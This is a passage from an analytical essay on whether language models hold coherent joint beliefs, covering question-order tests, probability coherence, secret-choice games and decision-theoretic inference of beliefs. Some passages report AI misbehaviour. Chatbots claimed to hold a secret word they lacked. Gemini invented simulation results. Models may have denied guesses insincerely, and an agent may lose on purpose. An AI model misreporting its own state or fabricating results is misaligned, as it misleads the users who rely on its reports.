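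With many questions, the calculation becomes difficult. Consider a model of $x$ given $y$ in which $x$ matches $y$ 90% of the time whatever $y$ is, and a model of $y$ given $x$ in which $y$ differs from $x$ 90% of the time whatever $x$ is. No joint distribution fits both, since the two would have to match both 90% and 10% of the time. This conflict is easy to detect, but Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, proves that the general check is intractable when the two models are compact circuits, a form that covers neural networks. If all the probabilities are above zero, the problem is co-NP-complete, which means computer scientists expect no efficient general method for it. Emerson also proves, under a standard assumption, that some pairs of compact models fit a joint distribution that no compact circuit can express.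 So even if a joint distribution fits a network's answers, no network of reasonable size may be able to encode it in that form.

### When one question changes the next answer

People's answers also depend on what they have just heard. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents heard the question about Clinton first, and the rest heard the one about Gore first.

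| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% |
| Gore honest and trustworthy | 68% | 60% |

No single distribution fits both halves of the poll, because each man's rating depends on the order. But one quantity hardly moved. The share of respondents who gave different answers about the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Write $q$ for the difference between these shares:

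$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ}),$$

where $P_{AB}$ refers to respondents who heard question A first. The QQ equality ("quantum question" equality) states that $q = 0$. Wang and Busemeyer derived it from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, without supposing that brains are quantum devices. In 2014 Wang and colleagues found that it held approximately in 72 datasets, most of them national surveys.

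It would be easy to conclude that a system obeying the equality works the way the quantum model describes. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives a much simpler mechanism that satisfies it exactly. With probability $r$ the system repeats its first answer, and otherwise it answers the second question as if nobody had asked the first. If $u$ and $v$ are the chances of a yes to A and to B when each comes first, the two answers differ with probability

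$$(1-r)\,[\,u(1-v) + (1-u)v\,].$$

Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves this unchanged, so the order makes no difference.

Applied to the poll with $u = 0.50$ for Clinton, $v = 0.68$ for Gore and $r = 0.4$, the mechanism predicts ratings of 57.2% for Clinton and 60.8% for Gore when each is asked about second, very close to the real ones. But it predicts a disagreement rate of 30% in both orders, and the real figure was about 22%, probably because people who trusted one man already tended to trust the other before anyone asked. Kang also reports that Wang and colleagues had tested a repetition model against human data and rejected it. The mechanism is therefore a poor account of voters, but it shows that a system can satisfy the equality without a joint view of the two men, using only two separate probabilities and a tendency to repeat its first answer.

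Contextuality-by-Default, a framework developed by Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala, starts from the fact that marginals shift. It treats "A asked first" and "A asked second" as two different variables, and allows for as much change between them as the shift in the marginals requires. If Clinton's rating moves by 7 points, at least 7% of respondents would have answered differently in the other order. Suppose that exactly 7% would have changed their answer about Clinton and exactly 8% their answer about Gore. A respondent's two answers can match in one order and differ in the other only if at least one of them changes, so the disagreement rate can move by at most 15 points. In general, the criterion is

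$$|q| \;\le\; |\Delta_A| + |\Delta_B|,$$

where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the shifts in the two marginals. In the poll, $|q|$ is 0.004 and the allowance is 0.15. Researchers call a system contextual in this sense only if $|q|$ exceeds the allowance.

Exceeding the allowance still doesn't rule out a joint state. Suppose a system stores a single bit, set by a fair coin toss, and reports it in answer to both A and B. Answering B then flips the bit, while answering A doesn't change it. The two answers always match if A comes first and always differ if B does, so $|q| = 1$. Every marginal is 1/2 in both positions, so the allowance is 0. The system therefore counts as maximally contextual even though its whole state is one bit, because the criterion allows only for disturbances that show up in the marginals.

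### Order and context in language models

Kang tested the equality on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were copies with the names changed (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replaced Clinton and Gore), and five were new. Using a form of branching, Kang read off the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to the first question, wrote each answer into its own copy of the conversation, and measured the probabilities for the second answer in each copy. Kang then repeated this with the questions in the opposite order. For the 13 pairs answered with A or B, Kang swapped the letters assigned to the two options in half of the measurements.

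For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model was nearly deterministic, meaning that it gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. When told to answer like an average American adult in the year of the survey, it remained nearly deterministic on 7 of the 8 pairs tested. By Kang's margin of 0.02, 13 of the 18 pairs violated the QQ equality.

The choice of letters had a large effect. For the Clinton–Gore pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, and for four pairs the assignment determined whether the pair satisfied the equality. In one pair that satisfied it, the marginals moved by 39 points in opposite directions, so satisfying the equality is not evidence of a stable opinion.

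Kang certified no pair as contextual; sixteen were within the allowance and two were indeterminate. This result was close to guaranteed, because a fully predictable system can't exceed the allowance under a single assignment of letters. If reversing the order changes whether its answers match, one answer has flipped, and that alone shifts a marginal by 1. Kang therefore presents the study mainly as a warning about measurement. These tests were designed for populations of respondents, and a model that is 99% sure of each answer does not behave like a population.

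Other researchers report strong contextuality. Lo and colleagues filled a template containing two nouns and two ambiguous pronouns with words from Simple English Wikipedia, and took probabilities from BERT, a language model from 2018. Of about 52 million cases, about 37 million (71%) were contextual under Contextuality-by-Default, but only 77,118 (0.15%) were contextual under another method that also allows for shifting marginals. We can learn little about BERT from the count because it differs so much between two reasonable corrections.

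Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026), in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, report violations of Bell's limit in all 32 models they tested. They gave separate copies of a model a sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", and a persona, such as a bus driver or a foreign surgeon, that served as the measurement setting. In a second request, they had a model sort the interpretations into two meanings. The absolute value of $S$ exceeded 2 in 35.6% of the combinations of model, words and sampling settings (577 of 1,621).

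They varied the word order and the sampling settings but describe no correction for shifting marginals. The design also makes a genuine violation hard to believe, because the copies shared no state. If each copy's interpretation depended only on its own persona and on chance, we could draw all four interpretations in advance, and the true value of $S$ could not exceed 2. Each combination had only ten trials, so its average can have a standard error of 0.3, and a sum of four such averages can have one of about 0.6. The values clustered around 2, where errors of that size would push many over the limit. Some reached 4, well above the quantum maximum of about 2.83. Sampling error, or some difference in how the comparisons were made, seems a more likely explanation than an absence of definite meanings.

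Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, used more controls. They had five open models fill a blank with "he" or "she" in sentences like "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". In some runs, an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic. In others, the earlier sentence was irrelevant and had no pronoun, such as "The sky is blue". They presented the two options in both orders and collected at least 200 valid answers per setting. The customer's pronoun strongly affected the choice for the mechanic, and most of the correlation with gender stereotypes disappeared when the earlier sentence was added.

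That much is convincing evidence that irrelevant context changes the answer. Kumar and colleagues go further and report that 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, were contextual even after they subtracted the shifts in marginals. I would put little weight on these percentages. The models chose only one of the two pronouns, since the experimenters had fixed the other. The order of the options also mattered a great deal: for GPT-OSS-20B, more than a quarter of pairs were contextual in one order and 3% in the other. And the printed formula has a problem. It codes the answers as +1 and −1 and takes the average of their product to be the product of their averages. But for any averages $x, y$ in one order and $x', y'$ in the other, all between −1 and 1,

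$$|xy - x'y'| \;\le\; |x - x'| + |y - y'|,$$

so a formula of that form could never find a contextual pair. The reported percentages must come from some other calculation.

### Probabilities that a model states outright

A questioner can also ask a model for its probabilities directly. The answers can fit a joint distribution only if they obey the laws of probability. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance fails this test. Someone who treats those numbers as fair prices will pay $1.10 for two tickets that together always pay out $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when they fit some joint distribution. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate and train language models, since the check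 does not require knowing which events happen.

Earlier work tested one law at a time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of "P and Q" to equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The researchers then built a forecaster that corrected its answers by comparing them with its answers to related questions. It did better on the checks they had optimised it for, but not on the others. If the corrections had exposed an underlying coherent set of probabilities, we might have expected it to do better on the other checks too.

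Scores on different checks can vary widely within one model. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models broke the conjunction rule ("P and Q" can't be likelier than P) in 0% to 10% of English items. The same models went wrong in 28% to 33% of cases on a second check, which tested whether probabilities keep moving in the right direction as a cause gets stronger. The conjunction rule is a textbook example from psychology, so the models may simply have learned to recognise it.

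Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead tested everything that the laws of probability imply for a set of events. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They used 14 overlapping events and asked about each in a fresh session. Their measure of incoherence is

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{i}\, \left|\,p_i - \pi(E_i)\,\right|,$$

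where $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $E_i$ and $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions. It gives the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any single answer. It also equals the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The total is off by 0.0334, and spreading the correction over the three answers changes each by about 0.011.

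The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' accuracy was similar. Rounding could account for only 0.00005. The researchers looked for causes using GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days made it less coherent. So did adding irrelevant remarks to the request, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Randomness was not the main cause, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single request.

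Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested three models on 30 sets of related events, checking whether probabilities added up to 1, whether a broader event was at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the share of sets with violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

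One suggested explanation is that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. The results fit that explanation, and they are evidence against the idea that a model takes its answers from one fixed distribution regardless of wording. Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of a joint state than coherence across conversations, because a model that answers each question separately can still check its earlier replies.

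The failures across chats may have another explanation. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that incoherent reports can mean either that the system's beliefs break the laws of probability or that the reports misstate those beliefs. For example, a system might store a probability of 1/3 for each of three candidates but say "40%" whenever someone asks about a candidate by name, so that its reports add up to 120%. Each chat starts afresh, so earlier questions can't affect the report, but the wording of the question can still distort it. Alternatively, different wordings might draw on different sets of beliefs, each coherent on its own, which philosophers call fragmented belief.

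### Updating on evidence

A joint distribution also fixes how probabilities should change when new evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares how models' probabilities change with the change Bayes' rule requires, given the models' other answers. Across five families of models, the larger and more capable ones followed the rule more closely. Sobotka and colleagues, whose probes recovered hidden facts from models playing games, found that in early rounds the decoded beliefs changed in a more Bayesian way than the models' stated beliefs. At least in those rounds, the stated probabilities did not accurately reflect the models' internal beliefs. The updating got worse as the games went on.

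Filbry and colleagues tested updating in two settings. In Twenty Questions, they compared a model's probabilities for animals with those that followed from its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. In an invented world of proteins, they gave the model all the probabilities it needed and compared its answer with the exact one. Models that had to answer immediately did badly in both settings. Models that could write out their reasoning first came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the protein world. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. A harder version of the protein world had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented simulation results there until the researchers let it run code, after which it closely matched the correct probabilities.

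The successful models calculated in text, from a problem given in the prompt. A joint distribution fits their answers, and the written working may well contain it, but this doesn't show whether the network held one before it started to write. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their probabilities and carry it from one conversation to the next. Such a record would be a representation of joint beliefs that anyone could read, provided the system based its answers on it.

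## Secret-choice games and whether anything was chosen

When a user regenerates the final reveal in a game of Twenty Questions, a chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues take this as evidence that the possible objects are in superposition, and they extend the idea to characters. On their account, a conversation gradually narrows the range of characters that a chatbot playing a helpful assistant could be, but the chatbot never settles on one well-defined character.

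The test is better evidence that the chatbot had no fixed object than that it held a range of them. The program with ten probabilities would name different numbers if we reran its final reveal, but so would a system that holds nothing in advance and, when asked, makes up an object that fits the transcript. Regenerating the reveal a thousand times can't distinguish the two systems. Each reveal names one object, so in both cases the frequencies add up to 100% and look like a distribution.

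Yes-or-no questions are more useful because their answers can be inconsistent. If everything the model says about its number comes from one distribution, the share of reveals that name 7 should equal the share of yes answers to "Is it 7?", and the yes rates for all the numbers should add up to 1.

### Asking about every number

Huang and colleagues asked about each number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate runs at temperature 1, always after the same opening exchange.

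| Model | Sum of the ten yes rates |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.465 |
| o3-Mini | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |

Eleven of the 17 models had sums below 0.05 (one was listed as −0.005, which is impossible and presumably a misprint), and seven never answered yes in 2,000 runs. Neither size nor training in reasoning reliably helped. The small LLaMA model came closest to 1.

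A sum near 1 does not show that a model had a number in mind. The text before the question was the same in every run, so any number the model had already chosen would have been the same too, and we would expect a yes rate near 100% for that number and near zero for the other nine. The August version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. At best, a pattern like this is evidence that the model had a distribution over numbers rather than a commitment to one.

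Even the distribution is doubtful. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on the same model with different ranges:

| Numbers to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of yes rates | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.005 |

A model that answered from a distribution would score 1 in every column. This model scored about 2 with nine numbers and about 1 with ten, so the score for ten looks like a coincidence.

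A sum near zero counts against both a commitment and a distribution, provided the answers are sincere. A committed player has to say yes to one of the numbers. A player that gives each number a probability of 1/10, and says yes that often, has a probability of $0.9^{2000}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-92}$, of never saying yes in 2,000 runs. However, a system could hold the ten probabilities and still never say yes if it always gave the likelier reply. Huang and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which the model has no number and judges that a guess with a 1-in-10 chance is probably wrong.

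Neither explanation works for the range of two, where GPT-4o denied both 1 and 2. It must have given at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more, so a rule of giving the likelier reply should have produced a yes to one of them, except in an exact tie. A guess between two numbers is right half the time, so there was no reason to expect a guess to be wrong.

The model may not have been answering sincerely, though. Huang and colleagues say that their test assumes honesty, and a player who picks 7 but denies every first guess to keep the game going also scores zero. Language models learn from human-written text, in which first guesses are usually wrong, so a habit of denial would not be surprising.

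The tendency to say yes to 7 is also hard to interpret. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of runs and to 6 in 8.5%. It could be picking 7 in almost every game, or it could be picking nothing and recognising 7 as the typical choice when asked, since people asked for a number also favour 7. The sum of 2.18 for a range of three makes the second explanation more likely, at least for this model, because a player with one number can't truthfully say yes to two.

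### Keeping a long game consistent

A player with an object in mind doesn't need to remember the earlier questions. To answer "is it heavier than a cat?", the player compares the object with a cat, which is no harder after 200 questions than after two. A player without an object has to check each reply against everything said before. Huang and colleagues therefore reasoned that if nothing was chosen, contradictions should build up in long games.

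Their yes–no game used 60 objects and up to 250 random questions comparing the secret object with others by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A game ended in failure when no object on the list fit all the answers. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200, with an average of about 75 questions.

They also ran a control that undercuts their interpretation. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it still failed in 158 of 200 games. When they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects, it failed in 145. Huang and colleagues treat the improvement as confirmation that the main difficulty is holding on to a hidden object. But the model still failed in nearly three-quarters of games when given both the object and the rankings, so another problem accounts for most of the failures. GPT-4o did worse when given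 the rankings without the object, failing in 194 games.

Success would not prove much either. In a similar game in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model picks a secret word from a fixed list and answers questions about the categories it belongs to. The model loses if, for example, it says yes to a category after its earlier answers have ruled out every word in that category. The questioner sometimes asks about things that earlier answers have settled, to try to catch a contradiction. This is a good test of logical consistency, but a program could win every game by keeping a list of the words still possible, without ever picking one.

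Huang and colleagues' last experiment is based on mathematical magic tricks. The model imagines some starting values and transforms them step by step, in a way that guarantees a certain relation at the end whatever the values were. The models failed to preserve this relation when the starting values were not in the conversation, though models that wrote out long reasoning did better. A wrong ending shows that the model did not carry out the steps correctly on any starting values, but a right ending is less informative because it can be produced without choosing any. If someone asks you to think of a number, double it, add 10, halve the result and subtract your original number, you can say "5" without having thought of a number.

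### Does the choice drift?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to follow a model's choice through the game. They gave it ten candidates, labelled 0 to 9, and told it to pick one secretly. A second model asked yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the first model for its candidate's label in a separate copy of the conversation, so the main game continued without that question. In one version the candidates were numbers between 0 and 99, and in another they were named things such as animals.

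The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changed, divided by the number of turns.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

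In almost every game, the reported choice changed at least once, though the answers were often consistent. GPT-4o changed its reported number on 43% of turns, yet the model that judged the transcripts found no contradictions in GPT-4o's games. Random token sampling can't be the main cause of the drift, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 for the player with the secret, except in some reasoning versions where the provider didn't allow it.

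Luo and colleagues call what they measured the model's "internal belief state", which is misleading. They asked the model a question and recorded either its reply or the probability it gave to each of the ten labels it could reply with. Both are outputs rather than activations, so this is a behavioural test like the others.

The drift rates are also weaker evidence against joint belief than they appear. Suppose the program with ten probabilities names the likeliest surviving candidate whenever someone asks for its choice. A question that splits the candidates evenly has a 50% chance of eliminating the one it would have named before, and it must then name another. We would therefore expect a drift rate of up to about 50% from a system that answers from a joint distribution, while each question still halves the candidates. Luo and colleagues define hidden drift as a switch between two candidates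 that fit the same answers, which would be stronger evidence against joint belief, but their drift rate counts every change. The 100% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to explain this way, since every answer would have had to rule out the number it had just named.

They then tried to remove the drift by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,009 consistent dialogues. The training penalised the model when the probabilities in its later reports moved away from those in its first one. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the judge found a contradiction in every game both before and after training. Training the model instead to reply with the correct label cut the share of contradictory games from 100% to 14%, but left the drift rate at 32%.

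A model can learn to keep reporting the same number while its yes-or-no answers still contradict one another. Whatever keeps the number steady is therefore not a joint-belief representation, which would also have to make those answers consistent.

### Was there anything to drift?

Saying that a choice drifted assumes that the model had made one. Shkolnikov objects that a report after turn five cannot establish what the model had chosen at turn one. The question about the choice is new text, so it changes the model's state before the model answers. Moore studied this kind of disturbance in sealed machines. Asking in a separate branch keeps the disturbance out of the main game, but the reply still comes from a state that includes the question.

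Shkolnikov tested this on two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The software presented ten options, told the model to choose one secretly, and wrote the model's reply ("DONE") itself. Identical conversations put a model in identical states, so the spread of its later answers over all ten options can't reflect different choices made earlier in different runs. In a control, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," and the model gave about 99.9% of its answer probability to that option. When asked for the option's value instead of its position in the list, both models were right in all 160 cases.

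In another version, sampling picked an option and the software then wrote it into the conversation. The model's later answers followed that option in about 99% of branches. The kind of drift Luo and colleagues reported also fell to essentially zero once the input contained a choice. They had noted that the choice shifts unless the target is in the model's context.

The models explained choices as readily as they reported them. When asked why they had picked an option, they gave reasons for whichever one had come up. When the input supplied both a choice and a reason for it, they repeated that reason. A plausible explanation is therefore no better evidence of an earlier choice than the report is.

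In the control, the same questions get a stable answer when there is a number to find, so the drift is not just a failure to understand what the questioner wants. But the 99.9% result is little evidence of memory in the ordinary sense, because the model could read the number in its input each time. It also doesn't show whether a network can make a choice of its own and hold it in its activations without writing it down. The argument about identical states doesn't rule that out, and researchers have recovered secret words from the activations of models trained to keep them. However, such a choice would have to be the same in every identical game, and the answers varied when no number was supplied, which suggests that these two models hadn't made one.

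### Choices written in hidden text

Baldelli and colleagues measured the effect of returning a model's hidden reasoning to it on later turns. In their branching test, a model succeeded at a game of Hangman if it kept its word secret, confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected four others that fitted the letters so far. They played 50 games with each of four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families.

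When the software discarded the reasoning after each turn, the models succeeded in 2% to 12% of games. When it kept the reasoning, they succeeded in 82% to 98%. The low scores are roughly what a player without a commitment would get. Suppose that only the five tested words remained, each with probability 1/5, and that the player drew afresh in every branch. It would confirm its revealed word and reject the other four with probability

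$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^4 \approx 0.08.$$

So the failures are evidence that the models had not chosen a definite word, but they don't show much about whether the models held a distribution over words. GPT-OSS-20B mostly denied every candidate word, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several.

The model doesn't need to keep all its reasoning, only its choice. When the software made the model rewrite a private note every turn, typically in under 100 tokens, the success rate in Hangman was 76% to 100%. Four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve information from the conversation, never got above 14%. In one game, the notes retrieved by one of these systems included the rules and the letters the user had guessed, but no secret word.

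The same models became consistent when the software returned their notes to them, which is good evidence that the word written there helped produce the answers and wasn't merely stored. This supports claim (c) for the model and its notes taken together, but it doesn't show that the network could do the same without the notes.

In a second game, the models played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. Without access to their earlier reasoning, they succeeded in 2% to 26% of games. Keeping the reasoning raised this to between 54% and 82% for three of the models, but only to 16% for Qwen3-32B, which tended to reveal the illness. A student practising with such a system could complete a whole interview without the model ever having settled on an illness.

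Commercial chatbots had the same problem. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to host a game of Hangman. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY on the first turn. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini said no, and the summary now referred to JUNGLE. The model had made a definite choice and then lost it, apparently because the text containing it was not carried over to the next turn. All three chatbots later conceded that they had no stored word, but only after the user asked them to admit it if they could not see one in the conversation.

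Some newer models say this without being asked. In Opper's *Pick a number between 1 and 10 but do not tell me*, an online exchange among four models, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it had picked a number, but that it carried no hidden state between turns and would really settle on the number only when it revealed it. After reading this, Gemini 3.1 Pro withdrew an earlier claim about "unseen computational states". GPT-5.4 had already revealed its number, 7. Opus's description is accurate for a system without saved reasoning, but a model could have learned it from text about chatbots, so it isn't evidence that the model can inspect its own state. There are still few tests of secret choices on 2026 models. Shkolnikov's, the most careful of them, used fairly small models and measured their replies without hidden reasoning.

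Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could write its object in code in the visible conversation instead of in hidden text. The model could decode it on every turn, and the game would still be fair for a user who couldn't read the code. This doesn't contradict Baldelli and colleagues' theorem, because the public transcript would contain the secret.

### Settling on an answer before stating it

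All these games test whether a choice lasts from one turn to the next. Within a single reply, a model can settle on an answer some time before stating it. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to identify when this happened in a small open model that did sums and then gave a yes-or-no verdict.

At each token of the reply, they calculated how probable the model would make each verdict if it had to give one there and then. The measure is

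$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

which is positive when the model favours yes. They counted the answer as settled from the first point at which the model favoured its eventual verdict by at least 88% to 12% and did not switch sides or drop below an even preference before stating it. In the basic task, which asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens on average and the preference had settled about 17 tokens earlier.

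The measure follows what the model is going to say, whether or not that answer is true. In a harder task, which required comparing two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time, but the side it favoured just before the verdict always matched the verdict. In eight of the wrong cases, it had settled on the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before the verdict.

At temperature 0, stopping the model halfway and checking whether it finishes with the same verdict can't show when it committed to that verdict. The model always picks the most probable token, so restarting it from any point in its own reply reproduces the rest of that reply. By this test, it would count as committed from the first word. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probabilities.

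That result makes it reasonable to say that a model can favour an answer before stating it, but it doesn't transfer easily to secret numbers. The four numbers in the question determine whether their sum is even, so the preference can settle as the calculation progresses, whereas a request to think of a number gives no reason to favour 4 over 8. The measurement also concerns a single verdict and depends on the exact words that count as yes or no. To test whether a settled preference belongs to a joint state, someone would have to branch the reply where the preference settles and check whether the answers to related questions, such as whether the sum is odd or what its last digit is, had settled with it.

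## Recovering a model of the world from actions

People's choices can be better evidence of what they believe than anything they say. Someone may say that rain is unlikely and still carry an umbrella all day. Philosophers and economists have tried to measure belief through choices since the 1920s, and researchers now apply the idea to AI agents. An observer can give an agent thousands of tasks and watch what it does. Of all the ways to study a system from outside, this is arguably the best for revealing a model of the world.

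### Probabilities from preferences

Suppose Ana can choose between two tickets. One pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays $10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. She takes the rain ticket when the urn has 50 red balls, takes the urn ticket when it has 70, and has no preference when it has 60. The prize is the same, so her choice should depend only on which ticket she thinks is more likely to pay. We can infer that she gives rain a probability of 60%, although she never stated a number.

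In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that this works for all of a person's choices at once, provided they meet certain conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. And if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that shared result must not affect the choice between them. When these and a few more technical conditions hold, there is exactly one set of probabilities $P$, and one set of values $u$ for the outcomes (apart from the choice of scale), such that the person always picks the option with the highest expected utility:

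$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(\text{outcome in circumstance } s).$$

The probabilities cover every combination of events, so they form a joint distribution. If Ana's choices meet Savage's conditions, a joint model fits what she does, so claim (a) is true of her. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s, and Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that we should understand it as a way to measure partial belief. On that reading, we could use the theorem to measure how strong a person's belief is if they have one, but not to test whether they have one.

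The philosopher Lyle Zynda pressed this point in 2000. Suppose Ana's degrees of belief run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so that her belief in an event with probability $P$ is $b = 9P + 1$. Her belief in rain is then 6.4 and her belief in no rain is 4.6. These add up to 11, and no probabilities behave like that. But suppose she also uses a different decision rule and picks the option with the highest value of

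$$\sum_s \left[\,b(s)\,u(s) - u(s)\,\right],$$

where $u(s)$ is short for the value of the outcome in $s$. Since $b - 1 = 9P$, this sum is always nine times the expected utility, so she makes exactly the same choices as before. Zynda concluded that someone can be representable as having probabilities without having them.

One may reply that the new numbers are just the old ones in different units, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, discusses when two such descriptions differ in substance and when they differ only in notation.

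Some alternatives clearly differ in substance. Suppose $10 is worth twice as much to Ana on a wet day as on a dry one, and she gives rain a probability of only 3/7, or about 43%. Counting the dry-day value as 1, the rain ticket is worth 2 × 3/7 = 6/7 to her. The urn ticket with 60 red balls is worth 0.6 × (2 × 3/7 + 1 × 4/7), which is also 6/7. She would make the same choices as before on every bet about the weather, even though her belief about rain is different. Savage's result rules this out only by assuming that a prize has the same value whatever the circumstances, and her bets can't show whether that is true. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject such theorems as a foundation for decision theory, arguing that the definitions of belief and value people draw from them are either inaccurate or uninteresting.

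### Separating goals from planning

Ana chose well, given what she believed and wanted. When an agent is less rational, the observer also doesn't know how well it chooses. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be weak, or may be strong and losing on purpose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works, and looks for a planner and a reward function that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

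Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$. Another pair that fits has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives a pair that also fits, in which the person always does what they like least.

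Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as short as possible. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person would probably be longer, because it has to include all their biases and the strength of each. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible account also gives another account that is about as short. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as reasonable behaviour, that no observation can supply.

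This affects beliefs too, because a planner has to account for false beliefs, among other things. In the pair that rewards whatever the person does, the planner looks up the current situation, takes the action marked 1, and needs no beliefs about what will happen next. It chooses each action separately, much as a system might answer each question separately, yet it behaves exactly like a planner with a detailed model of the world.

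### Setting the goals and assuming competence

An observer who sets the agent's goals no longer has to infer them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if the observer sets the goals and the agent is good at reaching them, its choices reveal how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has no settled meaning. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimates of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

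They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in, that any state can be reached from any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

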